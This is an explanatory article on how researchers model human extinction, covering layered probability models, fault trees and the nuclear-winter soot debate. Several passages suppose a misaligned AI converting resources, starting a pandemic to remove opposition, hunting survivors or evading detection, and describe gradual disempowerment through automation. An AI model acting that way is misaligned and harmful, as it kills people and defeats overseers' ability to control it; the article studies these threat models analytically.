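# How researchers model and compare the ways humanity could go extinct

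## What counts as human extinction, and what are the two kinds of pathway to it?

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. Existential risk research, a young field that draws on philosophy, climate science, epidemiology and computer science, studies how this might happen. It focuses mostly on dangers that people create. Humans have survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural disease for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, inferred from this record that natural hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Humans have no similarly long record of surviving nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or machine intelligence.

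In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) identifies the first explosion of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk. Some people at the time worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people had to decide based on what they could rule out then.

Researchers describe two ways humanity could go extinct. In one, a disaster such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or the collapse of society breaks the systems that keep people alive, without being directed at anyone. In the other, an advanced AI pursues a goal of its own and uses land, energy and matter for it until people have nowhere left to live. Comparing the two is misleading if the definition of "extinction" is looser for one than for the other.

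### Extinction and its neighbours

Under a strict definition, an event that kills billions of people is not extinction if anyone survives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a surviving group that can no longer have children is not yet extinct either. They note that inferring extinction from infertility requires assumptions about biology and about whatever technology the survivors still have.

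A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide. To make this measurable, several forecasts define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Such an event can fall far short of extinction. By the figures in *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about 20% of the world's people, and humanity survived both. The deaths in each were spread over decades, so it is unclear whether either would meet the five-year limit.

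Civilisational collapse is the loss, across most of the world, of the states, trade and industry that sustain the present population. If a nuclear war caused this and the survivors went back to simple farming, humanity would not be extinct. But Bostrom thought that such a society might never recover to present levels, because earlier generations would already have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach.

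Human disempowerment means that people lose lasting influence over their future, whether or not they survive. It can happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem to do the job better. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. The result could be a large, healthy and prosperous population with no real say in important decisions.

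An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the possibilities into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The loss must be permanent. A collapse that survivors repair after five centuries would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but it would not be existential unless it also brought some other permanent loss.

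These distinctions matter when reading forecasts. In an invented example, the chance this century is 1% for extinction, 2% for permanent collapse and 5% for permanent disempowerment. The chance of at least one of these existential catastrophes is then between 5%, if extinction and collapse happen only alongside disempowerment, and 8%, if no two happen together. The exact figure depends on how the outcomes overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against calculating it by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one, which would assume that they are independent. Quoting the total as the chance of extinction would overstate that chance by a factor of five to eight.

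Conversely, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe. Distant descendants might change themselves so much that biologists would no longer class them as the same species, and Bostrom argued in 2013 that this could be a very good outcome. He therefore used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord also allows for successors to *Homo sapiens*, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe either if people had settled other planets and were living equally well there. In the scenarios that follow, people die and no such descendants carry on, so the plain biological meaning of extinction is enough.

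### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk is one that would kill people or cripple them beyond recovery. Car theft is a personal and endurable risk, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

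He then divided existential risks into four classes:

- Bangs are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life. His examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid and a badly programmed superintelligence.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently block their development into "posthumanity", his word for a future in which technology has carried people far beyond their present capacities. A society stuck at a primitive level for want of accessible fuel would be a crunch, and so would a stable world government of the kind in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.
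- Shrieks are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a narrow and poor version of what was possible. One human mind, copied into a computer and improved until it overpowers everybody else, might arrange the whole future to suit itself.
- Whimpers are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts until what people value has all but gone, for instance because a race to colonise space rewards whoever spends everything on sending out more probes.

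In 2013 Bostrom replaced these with four plainer classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The old names persist in the literature, but they sort futures by how things end, with little regard to the cause. Nuclear war and a runaway superintelligence are both bangs, although they would kill in quite different ways. The superintelligence also fits this class poorly, because it is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it outlives its makers then intelligent life has not, strictly, ended. Bostrom's own list includes a badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the bangs and once among the shrieks.

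*Calamity Theory*, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, calls the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because disasters that cause suffering on a planetary scale fall into a lesser category if anyone survives them. Bostrom had anticipated this worry, writing that calling a global risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor. He drew the line where he did because of future generations. Torres (2015) explains in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that, in a later version of the grid, an existential risk affects every generation that could come to exist as well as the people now alive.

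The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for this in 1984, and Bostrom quotes it at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. His reason was that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone would prevent all the human history that could happen in that time. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born will reject this ranking. Whether or not one accepts it, a war that kills everyone is a very different event from one that kills 99%, and is far harder to bring about.

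### The arithmetic of survivors

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026.

| Share of people killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

The last row is included because some studies use a threshold instead of literal extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise held in 2022, counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. A disaster would have to leave fewer than about one person in 1.6 million alive to meet that threshold. The choice of population figure hardly matters. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.3 billion for the same month, which would change the 99.99% row to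 830,000 and leave the final percentage the same to five decimal places.

Percentages obscure how hard it is to kill everyone, because the differences between near-extinction and extinction appear only after the decimal point. Counting tenfold cuts in population makes them clearer. Killing 99% of people takes two such cuts, reducing the population to 5,000 takes a little over six, and leaving nobody alive takes almost ten. Parfit's 99% war would be by far the worst event in history, but by this measure it would go only about a fifth of the way to extinction.

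An average death rate also doesn't show where the survivors are, and they will mostly be where the disaster was weakest. If a disaster killed everyone in the places where 99% of humanity lives, the other 1%, about 82 million people, would be in remote or well-stocked places. If a tenth of them survived, 8.2 million people would be left. A more severe disaster in the places where everyone died would not lower that number. To bring the world population below 5,000, the death rate in the remote or well-stocked places would have to rise from 90% to about 99.994%. Even a single unaffected town of 6,000 would keep the population above 5,000.

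*The Extinction Tournament* makes the same point with examples of refuges. People in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the blasts of a nuclear war and probably any nuclear winter that followed, and even the worst pandemic might miss some island or an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon. This is a blogger's judgement, not based on a model, but it seems to put the burden of proof in the right place.

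The table shows how many people are left after the killing, but not what happens to them afterward. Five thousand people living together with tools and seed might recover, while 820,000 scattered in small, hungry groups with no contact between them might dwindle over generations.

### Two kinds of pathway

An order-reducing catastrophe kills by destroying or disrupting the systems that people depend on, and it has no aim of its own. A large nuclear war is one example. Smoke from burning cities may darken and cool the Earth for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Harvests would fail, trade would stop, governments would lose control, and hunger may kill more people than the bombs did. Once the smoke cleared, crops could grow again. Any survivors would be left with a ruined world, but the disaster that ruined it would be over.

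In 2002, Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Such a machine is an optimiser, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal and works around obstacles to it. Resource conversion is its use of land, energy and matter for that goal on a scale that leaves no habitat for people. The machine need not hate anyone or even be conscious, but it does need enormous power, which Bostrom assumed without argument in that passage. His example therefore illustrates a mechanism but isn't evidence that the mechanism will ever operate.

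The two differ in how the danger changes as people die. The nuclear war becomes less dangerous as its weapons are used up and its fires burn out, and a remote valley may escape because too little of the harm reaches it. The optimiser causes destruction as a side effect of building, and each thing it builds can make the next step easier. The valley is safe only until the optimiser has a use for it. Unlike soot, an AI might also search for survivors if it expected them to get in its way, as *The Extinction Tournament* suggests.

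Many real scenarios mix the two kinds of pathway. A terrorist might use an AI to design a virus, in which case the AI is a tool and the disaster is an ordinary pandemic with an unusual origin. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intended) might start a pandemic to remove opposition, and only then begin to build. Or a war might leave governments too weak to control their existing AI systems. In these cases it makes more sense to classify each stage separately than to classify the whole scenario.

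A few threats fit neither description. Bostrom's list of bangs includes tiny self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere, converting matter as an optimiser would but without planning. It also includes a physics accident that changes the state of empty space and creates a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light. Neither process has an aim, but neither would fade before it reached people on the most remote islands. A process without an aim could therefore kill everyone in principle, though wars, diseases and famines would do so less easily because they act unevenly and tend to weaken.

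To compare pathways, then, researchers have to ask what would kill the last survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about AI, arguing that a process that devastates the world's institutions still needs some additional mechanism to eliminate the people who are left. Models that divide the path to extinction into layers treat the elimination of these survivors as the final layer. For a nuclear war or a pandemic, researchers need to identify what would kill scattered groups after the first wave of deaths. For an optimiser, they need a reason to think that the machine could and would extend its work to the last places where people can live, without stopping short or setting some of those places aside.

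## How do researchers model the steps from a disaster to extinction?

Researchers usually divide the path to extinction into stages and ask what could stop a disaster at each one. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence, all of which must fail for a disaster to end in extinction. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, by which they mean one severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Some people live far from the damage or have years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

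### The layered model

The chance that a particular disaster causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, is a product of three factors:

P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global | it starts) × P(no one survives | it is global)

The vertical bar means "given that". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the factors as *c*, *g* and *e*. The last factor, *e*, also covers cases where a few people survive at first but can never recover, and die out later.

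Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 20% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 0.5% chance of leaving no survivors if it becomes global. The chance that it causes extinction is then 10% × 20% × 0.5% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The disaster is fairly likely, but extinction is remote, mainly because even a global disaster of this kind would almost always leave survivors.

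Halving any one of the factors halves the result, to 0.005%, but equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Taking five points off the first factor halves the risk, while taking five points off the second lowers it by only a quarter. Taking a quarter of a point off the last factor is enough to halve the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each factor, and to ignore changes in percentage points.

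Planners can't always halve a given probability. A large asteroid does global damage almost as soon as it lands, so *g* is close to 100% and spending on response would achieve little. The money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget does the most good if planners spread it across them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

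The estimates of *g* and *e* must use the same definition of a global catastrophe. Many forecasters define one as the death of 10% of humanity, and a careless modeller could use that definition for *g* and a stricter one for *e*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster starts. Of the disasters that start, 20% kill more than 10% of people and 1% kill more than 99%, and a tenth of those that kill more than 99% go on to kill everyone. The correct product is 10% × 1% × 10%, which is again 0.01%. Multiplying 10% × 20% × 10% gives 0.2%, which is twenty times too high.

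Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort risks by how they get through each layer. A disaster may start through nature, ignorance, accident, malice, conflict or a failure to cooperate. It may be global at once, like the asteroid, or grow in a few large steps, as when a handful of people can launch a nuclear war, or in many small ones, like an epidemic. Their classes for the final stage bear most directly on the fate of the last survivors:

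| Class | How it defeats the last survivors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere people could live | A gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet |
| Vector | People carry it with them | A deadly virus with a long incubation period |
| Agency | Someone or something tries to reach everyone | An AI that kills people to prevent interference |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | A long winter after an asteroid impact |
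| Capability | Survivors lose an ability they need in the long run | A collapse with no recovery, then a second disaster |

The same type of weapon can lead to extinction through different final stages. If a false alarm sets off a nuclear war and everyone starves in the nuclear winter that follows, the last stage is a habitat failure. If some people survive the war but never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them, the last stage is a capability failure. Stored food might save people in the first case, but in the second they would need the means to rebuild an industrial society.

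Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside the possibility that a disaster of some other kind reaches everyone by chance, because that would take extraordinary bad luck. This seems right for the scattered survivors of a war or a famine. In an agency risk, however, a deliberate actor can anticipate the survivors' plans and respond to them, so *e* no longer measures only how much damage people can withstand.

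### Systems, spread and exposure

The product covers only one threat at a time, so it can obscure what several threats have in common. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies each scenario by which critical systems would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. The critical systems are things people depend on, ranging from basic physical conditions, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supply and health care. Harm can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves (a bacterium, a computer worm, an ideology), or through networks such as air travel.

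Avin and colleagues applied the first two questions to eight scenarios. An asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war have different origins, but each could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. The layered model treats them as three separate products with three separate values of *e*, but all three values depend heavily on whether people can eat while the sky is dark. A way of producing food without sunlight would lower all three values, so the researchers think such foods may deserve more attention than they first seem to.

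In their ordering of systems from low to high, the higher systems, such as modern food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size, while people depend directly on the lower ones to stay alive. Losing the higher systems could therefore kill billions and still leave survivors.

Avin and colleagues do not assign probabilities to any of this. They study disasters that kill a large share of humanity, so they do not consider who would survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see the two schemes as complementary, and note that threats to the same system can still require different policies. A natural pandemic and an engineered one may both attack the human body and spread by the same routes, but keeping dangerous information from malicious groups helps only against the engineered one.

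Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared as an article in 2018, have a different complaint. They think the field looks too hard for single spectacular events. They use a formula familiar from the study of ordinary disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and putting them up in an earthquake zone creates exposure.

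Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the constant need for food, water and air. Others come from neglect, like the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from careless choices, like relying on the same few staple crops worldwide. People create others on purpose. A country that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warnings from fallible systems accepts a greater danger of accidental war because that readiness helps to deter its enemies.

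This brings in a pathway that lists of hazards tend to leave out. A moderate shock that a robust society would absorb could push a fragile one into a long decline, perhaps with no clear start to the disaster. But the multiplication in the formula is mostly figurative, because Liu and colleagues give no units for hazard or exposure, so nobody could use it to calculate a probability. They suggest that slow, complicated routes may be more likely than sudden ones, but they don't estimate the probability of either. They also include a permanent loss of humanity's potential among the outcomes they worry about. Their case is much weaker for extinction alone, because a slow decline would still have to kill the last survivors.

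### Fault trees

Fault trees put several pathways in one diagram. Engineers use them to study how reactors and aircraft fail. They write the accident at the top and work downward through the events that could cause it, connecting events with AND and OR gates. An AND gate means the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

An argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, fits this form well. They draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a layer of safety and humanity is lost only if the danger passes through a hole in every one. In their usage, AI "destroys" humanity if it causes extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a time frame of a few thousand years. That is the event at the top of the tree. For it to happen, four safeguards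 must all fail:

- Scientific barriers do not keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity does not ban research into such systems.
- The goals of the powerful systems do not keep them from destroying humanity.
- People cannot reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

An AND gate joins these four. The first has an OR gate beneath it, because Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could become powerful enough. AI systems might improve one another until they far exceed human intelligence, or developers might build millions of systems of roughly human intelligence and put them in charge of much of the economy and of weapons.

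To illustrate the gates with invented numbers, suppose the self-improvement route has a 50% chance of happening and the large-numbers route a 20% chance. The chance of at least one happening is 70% if they never happen together, 50% if the second happens only when the first does, and 60% if they are independent. If they are independent and the other three safeguards fail with chances of 80%, 50% and 25%, the top event has a probability of 60% × 80% × 50% × 25% = 6%. Using 50% or 70% for the OR gate instead would give 5% or 7%, so the overlap between the two routes makes little difference in this example.

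Researchers have to estimate each probability at the AND gate as if the safeguards before it had already failed, as Cappelen and colleagues do in their own calculation. This matters because if the world has built extremely powerful AI and failed to ban it, developers may well be racing each other, and oversight could be worse than in an average future.

A fault tree can include more detail than a three-layer model, and it shows where one measure would block several routes. It represents feedback poorly, such as when a war weakens governments and makes further war more likely. The top event in this tree, "destruction", includes near-extinction and lost autonomy, so a modeller interested in extinction would have to add the condition that nobody survives and estimate it separately.

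### Three endpoints and no number

In a preprint from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki use failure-mode analysis to trace what would have to fail between an initial fault and a permanent outcome, and they ask for separate evidence at every step. They use separate probabilities for avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, along with a combined probability of avoiding all three after a catastrophe.

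They also object to multiplying together the factors that make an AI dangerous, such as capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. This makes the whole risk zero if any one factor is zero. But not every pathway requires autonomy, since a system with little of it could still help a person do enormous harm.

When they do turn to probability, they split the total in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

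The last term mainly covers the possibility that people could lose control gradually, without a disaster along the way. With invented values of 10%, 10% and 3%, the total is 4%, but modelling only the path through a catastrophe would give 1%. The last term is presumably much smaller for extinction alone, since it is hard to see how everyone could die without a catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to fill in these values because no agreed scale exists for most of their variables and they have no evidence for converting scores into probabilities. That is reasonable, but a government that must divide its money between pandemics and AI needs at least a rough comparison of the two, which their framework can't provide.

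### Where multiplication goes wrong

The layered formula follows from the basic rules of probability as long as each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the factors don't have to be independent. The error comes from estimating each factor for the world in general and then multiplying the results.

In the next example, also invented, the world is orderly 80% of the time and in disarray the other 20%. Disarray weakens both response and resilience.

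| State of the world | Share of the time | Disaster becomes global, if it starts | No one survives, if it is global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 80% | 10% | 0.1% |
| In disarray | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Average over time | | 20% | 0.5% |

The averages are the same as the figures in the first example, so multiplying them by a 10% chance of a disaster starting again gives 0.01%. But most disasters that become global do so during the disarray, when survival is also less likely. Calculating the two states separately gives 0.0008% for the orderly world and 0.0252% for the world in disarray, a total of 0.026%. Because of the shared cause, the true risk is 2.6 times the simple product. The correct value of *e*, given that a disaster has become global, is 1.3%, although its average over time is 0.5%.

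A disaster that passes one step can also be less likely to pass the next. A virus might spread everywhere because it leaves most people well enough to travel, and such a virus would be less likely than average to kill everyone.

Different threats also interact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves this out, and they illustrate it with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion meant that taxiing planes could not use separate routes as usual. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone when neither would have done so alone. Liu and colleagues describe a technology that could reduce one risk while increasing another. Surveillance with advanced AI might catch someone engineering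 a pandemic, but it might also reveal the location of hidden nuclear forces and so weaken the deterrence that depends on hiding them.

The halving rule also assumes that the other factors stay the same. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a protective measure can change which catastrophes remain. In the first example, if 1,000 disasters start, 200 become global and one causes extinction. If a better response prevents 100 of the global catastrophes, but only milder ones, the second factor halves from 20% to 10%. The extinction still happens, so the last factor doubles from 0.5% to 1% and the overall risk does not change.

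Another problem with a total for all threats is that it may be too low, because nobody can be sure the list of pathways is complete. Avin and colleagues suggest looking for gaps by working through unfamiliar combinations of systems and spread mechanisms, though they admit that even an exhaustive search within their scheme would not rule out surprises. It is also easy to count a pathway twice, which makes the total too high. For example, a virus designed with the help of AI could be listed under both "AI" and "pandemics".

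Multiplying a long chain of guessed probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low. If a scenario has ten steps and each is given an 80% chance, the product is about 11%, which may look reassuringly low. But if each step becomes likelier once the earlier ones have happened, and the right figure is 95%, the product is about 60%. Adding steps to a scenario makes it look less probable, even when the extra steps would follow almost automatically from the earlier ones.

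People can guess too high when the true chance is tiny. Someone unused to judging very small chances might put 10% on each of three stages, which gives 0.1%. If the real chance of the last stage is one in 100,000, the product should be 0.00001%, ten thousand times lower. Using a single best guess can also make the result too low. A researcher might think that *e* is most likely 0.1% but allow one chance in ten that it is 10%. The product should use the average of those possibilities, about 1.1%, which is eleven times the best guess. These errors can be largest in the final factor because humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no record for estimating how often a global catastrophe would leave no one alive.

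## Could a nuclear war and the winter after it kill everyone?

The explosions of a nuclear war would not kill everyone. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues modeled a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia and 4,400 warheads hit cities. They estimated that it would directly kill 360 million people, about 5% of humanity. If nuclear war can cause extinction, it must do so mainly through nuclear winter, which could starve people in countries that no bomb hit.

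A nuclear winter would begin with warheads setting cities on fire. Soot from the fires would have to rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Scientists have measured some of these steps, simulated others and assumed the rest. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that they largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

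### Warheads, fires and soot

The number of warheads and their targets are assumptions in every study, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The dispute is mainly about a scenario in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's main cities.

Scenarios for larger wars vary widely. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, criticises earlier studies in which countries fire tens of thousands of warheads or their entire arsenals. Its committee thought that firing about half an arsenal was more likely, and suggested baselines of 2,000 warheads for a large war and 150 for a regional one. It also asked for scenarios with a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. The mix could change the results a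 lot, because a missile silo in open country has far less around it to burn than a city centre.

Evidence about the fires comes mostly from the Second World War. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists the usual conditions for one:

- The fire covers at least 1.3 square kilometres.
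- Half the buildings in that area are burning at the same time.
- There are at least 4 grams of fuel for each square centimetre of ground.
- The wind is slower than 3.6 metres per second.

Only two cities have been attacked with nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb did not, probably because of the uneven ground. Most of Hiroshima's buildings were wooden, and the National Academies' committee warns that old fires may be a poor guide to modern cities. It also warns that scientists understand little about how rubble burns or how a blast wave affects fires that the bomb's heat has already lit.

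To estimate the soot from the India–Pakistan war, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and his colleagues multiplied population density by estimates of the fuel per person, the share of fuel that would burn and the soot from each gram burned. They then subtracted the soot that rain would remove. They had few data on fuel in South Asian cities, so they used figures from richer countries and halved them. The result was about 5 teragrams (Tg) of soot, or 5 million tonnes, which is 50,000 tonnes for each bomb.

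### Does the smoke rise high enough?

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where it doesn't rain, can stay up for years. Soot can also keep rising without heat from the fire, because the black particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them.

Scientists have watched wildfire smoke do this. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 rose as high as 16 km, according to KIT's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, and smoke from Canadian fires reached the stratosphere in 2017. But wildfires are a small test. According to the figures Xia's team uses, the recent Canadian and Australian fires sent up at most about 0.02 Tg of soot. The estimate for an India–Pakistan war is 250 times that, and the estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, 150 Tg, is 7,500 times that.

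For their 2014 study, Michael Mills and colleagues, including Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock, placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 km up instead of simulating the fires, as Hess explains. They chose that height to match simulations of smoke from the 1943 Hamburg fire and a 2001 Canadian wildfire. The stratosphere over India and Pakistan starts at 16 to 19 km, so the soot still had to rise to reach it. In their model, 60% to 70% of it did so within a couple of weeks. The simulated world then had its coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and lost 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas.

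Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires instead. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than 5 Tg, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 km, where rain could remove it. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted at most five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

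The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills's group had used, and got effects much like those in the earlier studies. Both groups used the same climate model, and their main results differ because they treat the fire differently.

In 2019, Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen published a critique that first objected to how little fuel the Los Alamos simulation had to burn. Los Alamos had modelled a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because data on it were available and partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. The critics calculated that the area the bomb would set alight held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, whereas a firestorm needs 4 grams. Toon's group had estimated 12.6 to 94.5 grams for the top 50 urban targets in India and Pakistan. The critics also objected that the simulation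 used dry, stable air and covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg had burned for hours.

The Los Alamos researchers conceded in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. They also ran new simulations to answer the criticism about fuel. Hess reports that raising the fuel from 1 gram to 4 grams roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The researchers defended running the simulation for only a short time by arguing that paper and other fine fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes. They said they had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which would overstate the amount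 by a factor of 10 to 100.

This reply's argument about fuel is weaker than it looks. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, more than four times what Mills's group assumed. With that much fuel, the Los Alamos conclusion depends on how high the smoke rises and on the correction for overcounting, which would reduce 22 Tg to between 0.2 and 2 Tg.

The objection about dry air has since gained support. When water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that even extreme fire plumes need this heat to reach heights that would alter the climate. To rise that far without it, a plume would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than its surroundings just above the lowest layer of air, and they found that simulated dry firestorms reached no more than about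 half that. A simulation in dry air would therefore tend to keep soot low however much fuel it had. But moisture also brings rain, and the Los Alamos team replied that rain might remove more of the soot than the 20% Mills's group had allowed for. Nobody has good measurements of how much soot rain would remove.

How high the smoke rises may also depend on a sharp threshold in the fire's heat. In simulations of the Australian fires, storm clouds formed abruptly once a fire gave off more than about 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. If city fires behave the same way, a modest difference in fuel could determine whether the smoke stays low.

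A third group modelled the same war at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory. Its paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), combines a model of individual fire plumes with a global climate model. In its simulations, fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect, ZME Science reported. The soot reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

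Ross notes that university and civilian scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal for the country that launched it, but he adds that neither side has been politically neutral. The Livermore study only partly fits this pattern, because it found severe cooling with some amounts of fuel but not with others. The amount of fuel in real cities therefore seems the most valuable thing to measure, and researchers could survey it in peacetime.

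### From dark skies to famine

Xia's team, which included Robock, Toon and Bardeen, published its study in *Nature Food* in 2022. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* said the study's worst case could bring 5 billion people to the brink of death. The study takes the amount of soot in the stratosphere as given, so the Los Alamos objections apply to all of its results.

The team simulated six amounts of soot in a climate model that covers air, land, ocean and sea ice. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the changes in the ocean into a fisheries model. They ran the case with the least soot three times and each of the others once.

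| War | Soot | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
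| India–Pakistan | 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The often-quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from the 37 Tg and 47 Tg rows. Those wars involve hundreds of warheads, each nearly seven times as powerful as the bombs in the first row's war, which is the one Los Alamos and its critics argued about.

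Average temperatures over cropland fall by 1.5 °C in the smallest case and 14.8 °C in the largest. For comparison, the whole world was about 5 °C colder in the last Ice Age than it is now. The cold is worst in the first year or two and lasts for more than ten years. The calories from the four crops fall by 7% in the smallest case, by up to 50% with 47 Tg of soot, and by about 90% with 150 Tg. Even a 7% drop would be larger than any since the United Nations began keeping records in 1961. The fish catch falls less, but fish supply too few calories to make up the difference.

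To estimate deaths from harvests, the team assumed that countries eat all their stored food in the first year and that all international food trade stops. It tried three ways of handling livestock: people go on feeding their animals as before, stop after the first year and eat some of the grain themselves, or split the grain evenly between people and animals. The table uses the even split. Within each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing.

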